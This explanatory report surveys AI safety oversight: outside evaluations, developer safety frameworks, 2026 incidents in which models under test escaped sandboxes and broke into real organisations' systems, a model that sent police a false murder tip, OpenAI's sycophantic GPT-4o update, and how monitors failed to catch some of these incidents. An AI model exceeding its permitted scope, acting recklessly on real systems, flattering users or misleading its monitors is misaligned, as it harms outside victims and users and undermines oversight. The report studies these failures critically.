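| METR's work in 2026 | Starting point | What METR could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four developers | METR's own assessment | Information from the participating companies | Companies could have information redacted, but METR notes any redaction important to its conclusions |
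| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's argument about misalignment | Only the company's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| METR, November | Anthropic's argument about automated research | The private report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

A reviewer who starts from a company's argument can find weak steps in it, as METR did with the February report, but will find it harder to spot a danger the argument never mentions. Even a perfect review of the section on automated research, for example, would have missed the contractors' unscreened conversations, which belonged to a different section. METR faced the same limit when it investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face under an agreement to examine only 18 days.

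Choosing the question doesn't give a reviewer complete independence either. For its November measurement, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of a benchmark index, although it tried other analyses. METR took no payment from the company but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own AI and so is far from independent.

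Even when outsiders ask good questions, companies may not act on the answers. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and specialist organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, but outsiders can't tell which. The paper compares AI evaluators with overseers in industries such as drugs, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to check that they have fixed the problem.

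## Frontier safety frameworks: which risks are listed and when they are checked

An outside reviewer can test a company's argument about a danger only if someone has decided that the danger needs one. Developers of the most advanced AI models make this decision in their frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies published a framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six more had promised to but had not when SaferAI, a nonprofit, compared the frameworks in 2025.

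### How a risk becomes a question

A typical framework turns a risk into a question in four steps. The developer chooses a domain, sets a threshold at which a model becomes dangerous, picks a test for whether a model has reached it, and decides how to respond if it has. The table shows these steps for two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

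| Step | Chemical and biological weapons | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Research in fields where very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself |
| Threshold | A model significantly helps people with only basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons | Models could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
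| Test | Evaluations of what the model can do | Evaluations of AI research only |
| Response | Programs that screen conversations, limits on access, and security against theft | Much stronger security, monitoring of all critical AI development, and outside review |

Each step of a framework can leave out part of a risk. Anthropic's description of automated research covers several fields, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. A model that greatly sped up the design of new missiles would fit the description, but those evaluations would not cover that ability.

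The wording of a threshold can also mislead. Anthropic counts AI progress as having doubled if one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline rate. In the policy's example, the baseline is a gain of 9 times a year, from three times as much computing power and three times better algorithms. Two years at that rate gives a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so "double" means 81 times in one year, not 18. A gain of 18 times would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate (log 18 ÷ log 9).

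Still, a written threshold lets outsiders dispute whether a model has crossed it. METR could argue that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, but only because the company had set one.

### Two to four dangers each

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the highest-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

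Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four risk domains. The most common were hacking, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which often included automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind covered all four. Companies also divided domains differently. OpenAI split loss of control into subcategories such as models copying themselves, hiding their abilities and undermining safeguards, so its staff have a separate question to answer about each.

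No company scored above 10% on finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might reveal some, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". None described a process intended to find new kinds of risk.

Companies also rarely explained what they had left out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on this. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk. For example, it had to be plausible, measurable, severe, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Such criteria are themselves oversight questions, and they exclude gradual harms that can still be remedied and harms that nobody has learned to measure. Neither company explained which criterion each excluded risk had failed.

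Cohere was more explicit. It excluded radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and autonomous AI because it considered studies of these risks methodologically immature. This reasoning could keep a risk off the list indefinitely if researchers mostly study the risks that companies already list.

The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, for example, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for work that was missing from a company's framework. A score of zero for finding new risks therefore means a company has made no public promise to look, although its staff may be looking. Scores can also overstate what a company does. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results.

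A company could also score well by setting a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it, because the study checked whether a process existed, not whether it was good. The ranking also depends on the criteria. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but a rival assessment that also considered other evidence gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The finding about new risks is more secure than the ranking because it held for all twelve companies.

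### Anthropic's revised policy

Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". In February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which drops its promise to meet that standard regardless of what competitors do. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

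In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the regular Risk Reports that the new policy requires, but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep.

The revision weakened a promise but improved some of the questions Anthropic must answer. Each Risk Report must now give the company's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, which partly explains why others are left out. It must also describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the last report. However, the policy does not commit Anthropic to any particular method of finding risks it hasn't thought of.

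These questions also arise outside public releases. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision lets a company add new dangers quickly, but it also lets a company drop a question when the answer becomes inconvenient. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final August 2025 version omitted. Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether xAI removed the thresholds for a good technical reason or because of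 commercial pressure. Anthropic at least records its changes in a public log.

### Rules in Europe and California

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary code that explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, developers that sign it must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

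The open search is stronger than an "other" box at the end of a form, because a developer has to carry it out even if nothing comes to mind. But the students with pruned fault trees knew their lists might be incomplete, and most still overlooked the missing branches. The developer also decides which further risks count as systemic. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this kind of discretion, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

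They also argue that the AI Act tacitly treats a system as having clear limits and fairly stable risks once its developer deploys it. An agent that chooses its own tools and adapts its plans fits this description badly. The testing incidents of 2026 raise a separate problem, because an agent can do harm before anyone deploys it.

California's SB 53 addresses that period more fully. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively internally. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model getting around its developer's oversight. But the developer must judge when internal use has become extensive, and it is unclear whether running a safety test counts as use at all.

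Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

Neither set of rules has made the less dramatic risks a priority for companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, notes that frameworks put less emphasis on risks such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images.

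### Should the list be short?

The best reason for a short list is that some harms are irreversible, a point Stelling and colleagues also make, even though they criticise the frameworks as too narrow. Airlines became safer partly by learning from crashes, but nobody can safely learn from an engineered pandemic. A developer also has to prepare a strong response for each threshold, such as security good enough to stop a well-funded thief, which is easier for four dangers than for forty. The auditors who used long checklists of warning signs became worse at recognising fraud, which is some reason to worry about a framework that covers everything.

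Companies can also address other harms outside these frameworks. Anthropic states that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that it addresses others through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. A team may therefore be working on a harm that is missing from a framework, but that harm usually has no threshold that could delay a release.

A company that relies on thresholds can easily miss harms that grow gradually. Suppose it compares each new model with the last one and investigates any harm that has grown by at least 25%. If a harm grows by 10% with each release, the company never investigates it, even though after ten releases the harm is about 2.6 times as large. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this problem because its Risk Reports must also assess the absolute level of each risk.

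Diffuse harms pose a similar problem. California's definition of a catastrophe requires a single large incident, but a fake intimate image usually has one victim, so even a million such images would not meet the definition.

A framework that checks each domain separately can also miss harms that combine several of them. For example, a thief robbing a company might have to break into its email system and then persuade an employee to approve a payment. If each step has a 5% chance of success without AI, the whole plan has a 0.25% chance. A model that raises the chance of each step to 20% raises the chance of the whole plan to 4%, a sixteenfold increase. If the AI developer's hacking and manipulation teams each flag only increases of fivefold or more, neither will flag this model, because the chance of each step rises only fourfold.

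A short list therefore seems reasonable for deciding when to stop a release, but much less reasonable for deciding where to look for danger. A developer could also publish its reasons for excluding other risks, ask someone to consider combinations of risks, and run a European-style open search, all while keeping its four thresholds and without having to prepare forty emergency responses.

### Tests that reached real systems

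All these frameworks depend on tests, and in 2026 several tests themselves did harm. The table compares some of the main cases.

| Test | Did the testers intend internet access? | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of hacking ability, July | No, the models escaped through an unknown software flaw | Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it in July |
| Hacking exercises for several Claude models, from January | No, somebody had misconfigured an outside partner's test environment | Anthropic searched old records in July and August |
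| A UK government hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the test, reported it in August |
| Anthropic's test of everyday web tasks, July | Yes | Anthropic reported it in October |

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also acted on real outside systems during tests. OpenAI's models were involved in further incidents at AISI and at Irregular, the company that ran the misconfigured tests for Anthropic. OpenAI reports that Irregular had again wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Developers that use the same testing company can evidently miss the same problem even if their own frameworks differ.

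Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the company's first account of the Irregular cases. In each exercise, the model had to find hidden data in a fictional organisation's network, but it reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems instead. Some models took real passwords and records.

Under Anthropic's policy, nobody had a clear reason to examine these exercises as a danger in themselves. Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned models in high-stakes settings. None concerns hacking, although the company tests for it before releases. Anthropic handles legal requirements such as SB 53's in separate documents. The threshold for misaligned models applies to systems with extensive access to sensitive assets. The models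 in these tests had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so they looked fairly safe by that standard.

The policy's triggers also fitted the tests poorly. A developer needs to know what a model can do before releasing it, so it tests the model early. It removes some safeguards to see the model's full ability, and may repeat an exercise thousands of times. Trying to answer one oversight question, how well the model could hack, therefore created a danger that the framework didn't cover. Anthropic acknowledged in July that a test containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", and that it had to change how it thought about such threats.

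### How much did the missing question matter?

The speed of the search is the best evidence that Anthropic could have found the problem earlier by asking. Staff began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and by the next day had identified the first three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. Before the review, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the environment was connected to the internet, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

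Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) admits that a company-wide security drive earlier that year had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Reviewing a small random sample would probably have missed the three incidents, which involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July. Even if reviewers recognised every intrusion they read, a 10% sample would have had about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing all six runs, and a 1% sample about a 94% chance.

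A question on a form might not have prevented the incidents, though. Everyone involved thought the environment had no internet access, and the models' prompts included this claim. If a form had included the question "Is the test isolated from the internet?", somebody would probably have ticked "yes". The testers needed to try the connection. This failure is therefore better described as a misconfiguration than as a missing question, although a requirement to try the connection would have exposed it.

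Misconfiguration cannot explain every incident, because AISI had deliberately switched on internet access for its test, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%), and that these actions affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default. Its monitoring seems to have worked better than a later search of transcripts. OpenAI reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers in the tests involving OpenAI's models on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

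In July, Anthropic considered the Irregular incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything around them was simulated. But in its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It also concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

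The company reached this view partly by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third model had stopped by itself in the original incident, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

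Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All the models faced the same situation, so the difference must come from the models. The figures are a poor guide to how often this would happen on real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

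Staff had already recorded milder forms of both behaviours in earlier system cards. Claude Fable 5, for example, had justified price-fixing in a business simulation after describing it as unethical. Anthropic had noticed this kind of failure but underestimated what it could lead to. Adding a category to a form would do less to fix this, because the category already existed.

But Anthropic's tests also had a gap, as they had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs about whether it was real. Anthropic has added such tests and expects that other gaps remain.

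### What the developers changed

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of rules. The table compares these rules with the incidents, though how much each rule would have helped is a matter of judgment.

| New rule | Where it would probably have helped |
|---|---|
| Tests have no internet access by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation | The Irregular and AISI incidents |
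| The model first tries to escape the test environment under close supervision | OpenAI's escape, if the attempt had found the same flaw |
| Testers check that the exercise has a solution | Cases where a model couldn't reach its fictional target and looked elsewhere |
| The prompt states which targets and actions are out of bounds | Opus 4.7, which responded to signs that it lacked permission |
| A monitor watches the model and alerts a person if it breaks the rules | Most of the incidents, if the monitor works |

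The rule about prompts advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording became false when the environment was misconfigured, and it may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. The new wording is an instruction, so it still applies if the environment is misconfigured again.

Monitors can fail too. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitors relied on the model's own reasoning for the most important question, whether the environment was real, and concluded that it was simulated and that no real harm was occurring. Monitors that blocked actions as they happened did better.

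These rules covered hacking tests, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes problems in other settings. These include submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on paid data. Some cases involved American government websites. The company judged the effects minimal and much less serious than those of the earlier intrusions.

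In one of these cases, a list of forbidden actions omitted form submissions. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions had banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

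A ban on submitting forms would have been easy to add to the list, but nobody had thought of it. A sensible person given the same list still would not have invented evidence about a murder, so the model's judgment also failed. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. This guards against more possible failures than another item on the list would, but it makes the tests less like real use.

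## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT made GPT-4o, then the default model, noticeably more sycophantic. Nobody seems to have considered form submissions until a Claude model sent one to the police, but in this case some of OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong before the release, and the company went ahead anyway.

Sycophancy in an AI model is a tendency to seek people's approval at the expense of accurate or useful answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of models that "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" to look better without actually improving. Users soon noticed this behaviour in the new GPT-4o. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions. OpenAI said it had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

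OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, described the checks before the release and what they found. Both are the company's own version of events, but in the second OpenAI is frank about a decision that turned out badly.

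### What each check asked

The update combined several changes to the model, including new ways of using feedback from users, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model then went through the usual checks.

| Check | What it asked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of test material | How good is the model at maths, coding and chat, and what is its personality like? | Generally good results |
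| Spot checks by experts, known as "vibe checks" | Does the model feel helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's principles? | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Will it help a malicious user do harm? How does it answer high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health? | OpenAI gives no separate result, but normally runs these before any trial with users |
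| A trial with a small share of users | Do people give it a thumbs-up, prefer its answers and keep using it? | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured whether the model agreed with people too readily. The safety tests mostly concerned users with bad intentions, but a sycophantic model can also harm a user who only wants encouragement.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had seen that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the flaw reached many people within a few days.

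### A missing question and an answer without weight

The question of sycophancy was missing from OpenAI's tests, although the problem was already known. Ethan Perez and colleagues had measured sycophancy in language models in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Researchers at the company were also studying the related problem of emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

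OpenAI's handling of the testers' unease was a different kind of failure, because here the company had asked a question and received a useful answer. The spot checks were meant to catch problems that the automated tests and user trials might miss, and this time they did. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of the testers' doubts, but no rule required it to act on them, and it decided that the good reaction from users mattered more.

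Adding a sycophancy test might not have been enough to stop the release. OpenAI already tested its models for deception and hallucination (making things up), but it used the results mainly to track progress, not to block launches. If it had treated a sycophancy score the same way, it could have released the update despite a bad score.

The two failures also made each other worse. Some testers were mainly worried about the model's tone and style, and a feeling that something is "off" is hard to weigh against favourable numbers. Testers could have measured this by asking a specific question. For example, they could have given the old and new versions 200 conversations in which the user was plainly wrong, and counted how often each agreed. A rise from, say, 20 agreements to 90 would have been much harder to dismiss.

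Whether OpenAI should have listened to the testers anyway depends on how often they object to good updates, which neither account includes. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed ones. If they also feel uneasy about 40% of the sound ones, an update that makes them uneasy has an 18% chance of a serious flaw, up from 10%. If they feel uneasy about only 5% of the sound ones, the chance is 64%. Hindsight bias makes the higher figure seem more plausible. But even an 18% chance might justify a few days' delay when hundreds of millions of people will use the updated model.

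### How approval became a misleading measure

OpenAI used user approval as a proxy for how well the model served people. This is often reasonable, since people can usually tell when an answer is useless, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is less informative, because people may give one for a correct answer or a pleasing one.

A trial based on approval can favour a sycophantic model. Suppose, for example, that the user has a bad idea in 20 out of every 100 conversations. The honest model points this out, and the sycophantic one praises the idea.

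| | Approval in the 80 ordinary conversations | Approval in the 20 with a bad idea | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Sycophantic model | 70% | 80% | 72% |

The sycophantic model wins by ten percentage points, entirely because of the conversations in which it misleads people. A larger trial would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice. But somebody could find the flaw in the same data by looking at the 20 conversations separately and treating the jump in approval as a warning.

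Researchers had evidence of this problem before 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

OpenAI had also used approval to train the model. Developers train chatbots partly with reward signals, scores that make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then judged the model in the trial partly by the same kind of ratings, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a fault that those ratings had encouraged.

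The timing of the ratings also made the measure worse. People rate an answer soon after reading it, but someone who quits a job or stops trusting a relative with ChatGPT's encouragement may not regret it for months.

Commercial pressure is another possible explanation, since people who like a chatbot tend to keep using it, and patterns of use were one of the trial's measures. OpenAI did not mention revenue in its accounts of the update. The company withdrew the update within days even though trial users had liked it, which suggests that it cared about more than approval, but by then public criticism had also given it a commercial reason to act.

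### The tests that came afterwards

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems in a model, including deception and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. The second promise matters more because it gives weight to warnings about problems that nobody has yet written a test for.

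OpenAI also admitted that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would test all future models for emotional reliance and for mental-health emergencies other than suicide, in addition to its existing tests for suicide and self-harm. The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how common these situations were and how much an updated GPT-5 had improved.

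| Situation | Share of weekly users | Automated score, before and after the update | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users in April, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people. These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Platformer pointed out that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year.

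The automated scores may exaggerate the improvement. On the psychosis and mania test, the share of answers that fell short dropped from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%, but clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o. The two results are not directly comparable because they involve different conversations and different earlier models. However, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 handled such emergencies better than GPT-4o, so one would expect the clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o to show the larger improvement. One possible reason the automated test showed more is that OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to define a good answer. The April trial had a similar weakness. The clinicians are a useful check, but they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

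By 2026 OpenAI was testing its models in long simulated conversations, with an AI playing a difficult user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports how often the models' answers in these conversations complied with its policies. On mental health, GPT-5.4 scored 98.5%, GPT-5.5 82.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. A permanent test can therefore show when a new model is worse than the last. But the drop may be partly misleading, because OpenAI builds these tests around cases that its existing models handle badly, which could lower the score of whichever model was in use at the time.

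OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol in mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and includes a separate test of emotional reliance for users under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published later that month, says that most tests in this area had focused on emergencies rather than everyday problems such as stress and difficult relationships. More than 80 mental-health experts helped develop MentalHealthBench, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included it two weeks later.

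Neither the July nor the August card has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the results, or may cover it under another heading, but a reader cannot tell from the contents whether the test OpenAI promised in May 2025 still helps decide releases.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families and other private plaintiffs have filed dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI. OpenAI reports that a court has grouped a number of the mental health cases in a single California proceeding. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*, the company denied responsibility in one wrongful-death case involving an American teenager and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help.

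On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their central allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it. They allege it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

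OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may predate that version. The states doubt that the current version is any safer.

The courts have not yet decided whether these allegations are true. The April update was in use for less than a week, so it could not account for all the alleged harms. But the states describe an agreeable chatbot that reinforces delusions, which closely resembles the flaw OpenAI admitted. The states say this behavior was a deliberate design choice, whereas OpenAI called it an unintended side effect. Internal documents could help settle that disagreement, and might also show what the testers wrote in April 2025, which OpenAI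 has only paraphrased.

### Learning or catching up?

A company that adds a question after each incident is less likely to repeat the same mistake. This counts as learning, rather than just catching up, if the new questions also help it find different problems. OpenAI's tests have broadened in this way, from flattery to emotional reliance, then to emergencies and everyday distress. But they broadened slowly. Emotional reliance became a standard release test six months after the April update, although OpenAI's researchers had been studying it before the update.

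A decision in August 2026 gives a better idea of how much OpenAI had learned about weighing conflicting evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for new ChatGPT models, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on the simulated self-harm conversations than the model it was replacing, with the share of answers that broke OpenAI's policies rising from 3.3% to 9.9%. The company launched it anyway, noting that undesirable answers had not increased in trials with real users.

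This resembles the April 2025 decision, since reassuring results from users again outweighed a warning from elsewhere. However, the 2026 trial checked whether the model gave bad answers, which is a much better question than whether people liked it. OpenAI also published the bad score and promised to investigate why the two results differed. The new model still did better on the test than the May 2026 version of ChatGPT.

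The trial could still have missed a real increase in bad answers to messages about suicide, because such messages are rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a trial with 200,000 messages would include about 100 of them. If the rate of bad answers to those messages tripled from 1% to 3%, the expected number would rise from one to three, too small a change to distinguish from chance. OpenAI itself had cited the rarity of these conversations as a reason not to rely on real-world measurements alone. A company could decide before a trial how large an increase in bad answers it must be able to detect, and delay the launch if the trial is too small to detect it.

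## Comparing what governance frameworks and benchmarks cover

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy only after it had released a sycophantic model. Developers and regulators could look for missing questions sooner by using coverage studies, which compare existing documents and tests with a long list of risks. Researchers choose a taxonomy (a list of risks sorted into categories) and a set of documents or tests, then score whether each document or test addresses each category. Its coverage is the share of categories it addresses. Stelling and colleagues used roughly this method to score company frameworks, as did Liang and colleagues to count model-card sections.

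The choice of categories can change a document's coverage score without any change to the document. Suppose a company's safety policy addresses discrimination and privacy but not weapons or loss of control. Under a taxonomy with those four categories, the policy covers 2 of 4, or 50%. If the researchers split discrimination into unfair treatment, toxic content and unequal accuracy, it covers 4 of 6, or 67%. If they instead split loss of control into evading oversight, self-replication and automated AI research, it covers 2 of 6, or 33%. Both splits come from real taxonomies. In the fault-tree experiments, splitting a branch made people think it was more important. Here, splitting a category gives it more weight in the percentage, even if nobody thinks it is more important.

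### Lists, laws and standards

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 43 existing lists of AI risks and sorted their contents into 23 subdomains. The average list covered 34% of the subdomains, and the fullest about 70%. By March 2026 the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 lists, in 24 subdomains. The fullest list then covered 20 subdomains (83%), but the average list still covered only 8 (33%).

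Only two of the 74 lists mentioned AI welfare, which concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient. About 7% mentioned multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. The search rules probably exaggerate these gaps, because Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single kind of risk, such as a report devoted to AI welfare.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has applied the same taxonomy to laws and policies. Its governance map, updated in April 2026, includes more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and standards run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The table lists the subdomains covered by the most and the fewest documents.

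| Five most covered | Five least covered |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure (rules too weak to manage AI) | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* used a language model to score documents because scoring 1,000 documents on 24 subdomains takes 24,000 judgments. In a pilot, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score more than 950. Six documents is a small test for a model that has to score documents ranging from federal bills to technical standards, and a systematic validation was still under way when the researchers published the update.

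The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model overestimates what documents cover when they use governance language. According to a summary of the April report, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, broad terms such as "risk management" lead the model to classify a document as addressing governance failure. These terms are common in AI policy, so the high ranking of governance failure is hard to trust.

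A model that counts documents too readily also inflates the figures for rare subjects. Suppose 2% of documents address multi-agent risks, and the model correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. Measured coverage will be 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the flagged documents will be mistakes. These false positives make gaps look smaller than they are, so the map's low scores are more believable than its high ones.

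The low scores are harder to interpret as evidence about governments. Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal. According to the summary, only 44% of the documents classed as binding law are in force, while 43% are defunct and 12% are proposals. A bill that died in committee therefore counts as much as a law, unless the reader filters the map by status.

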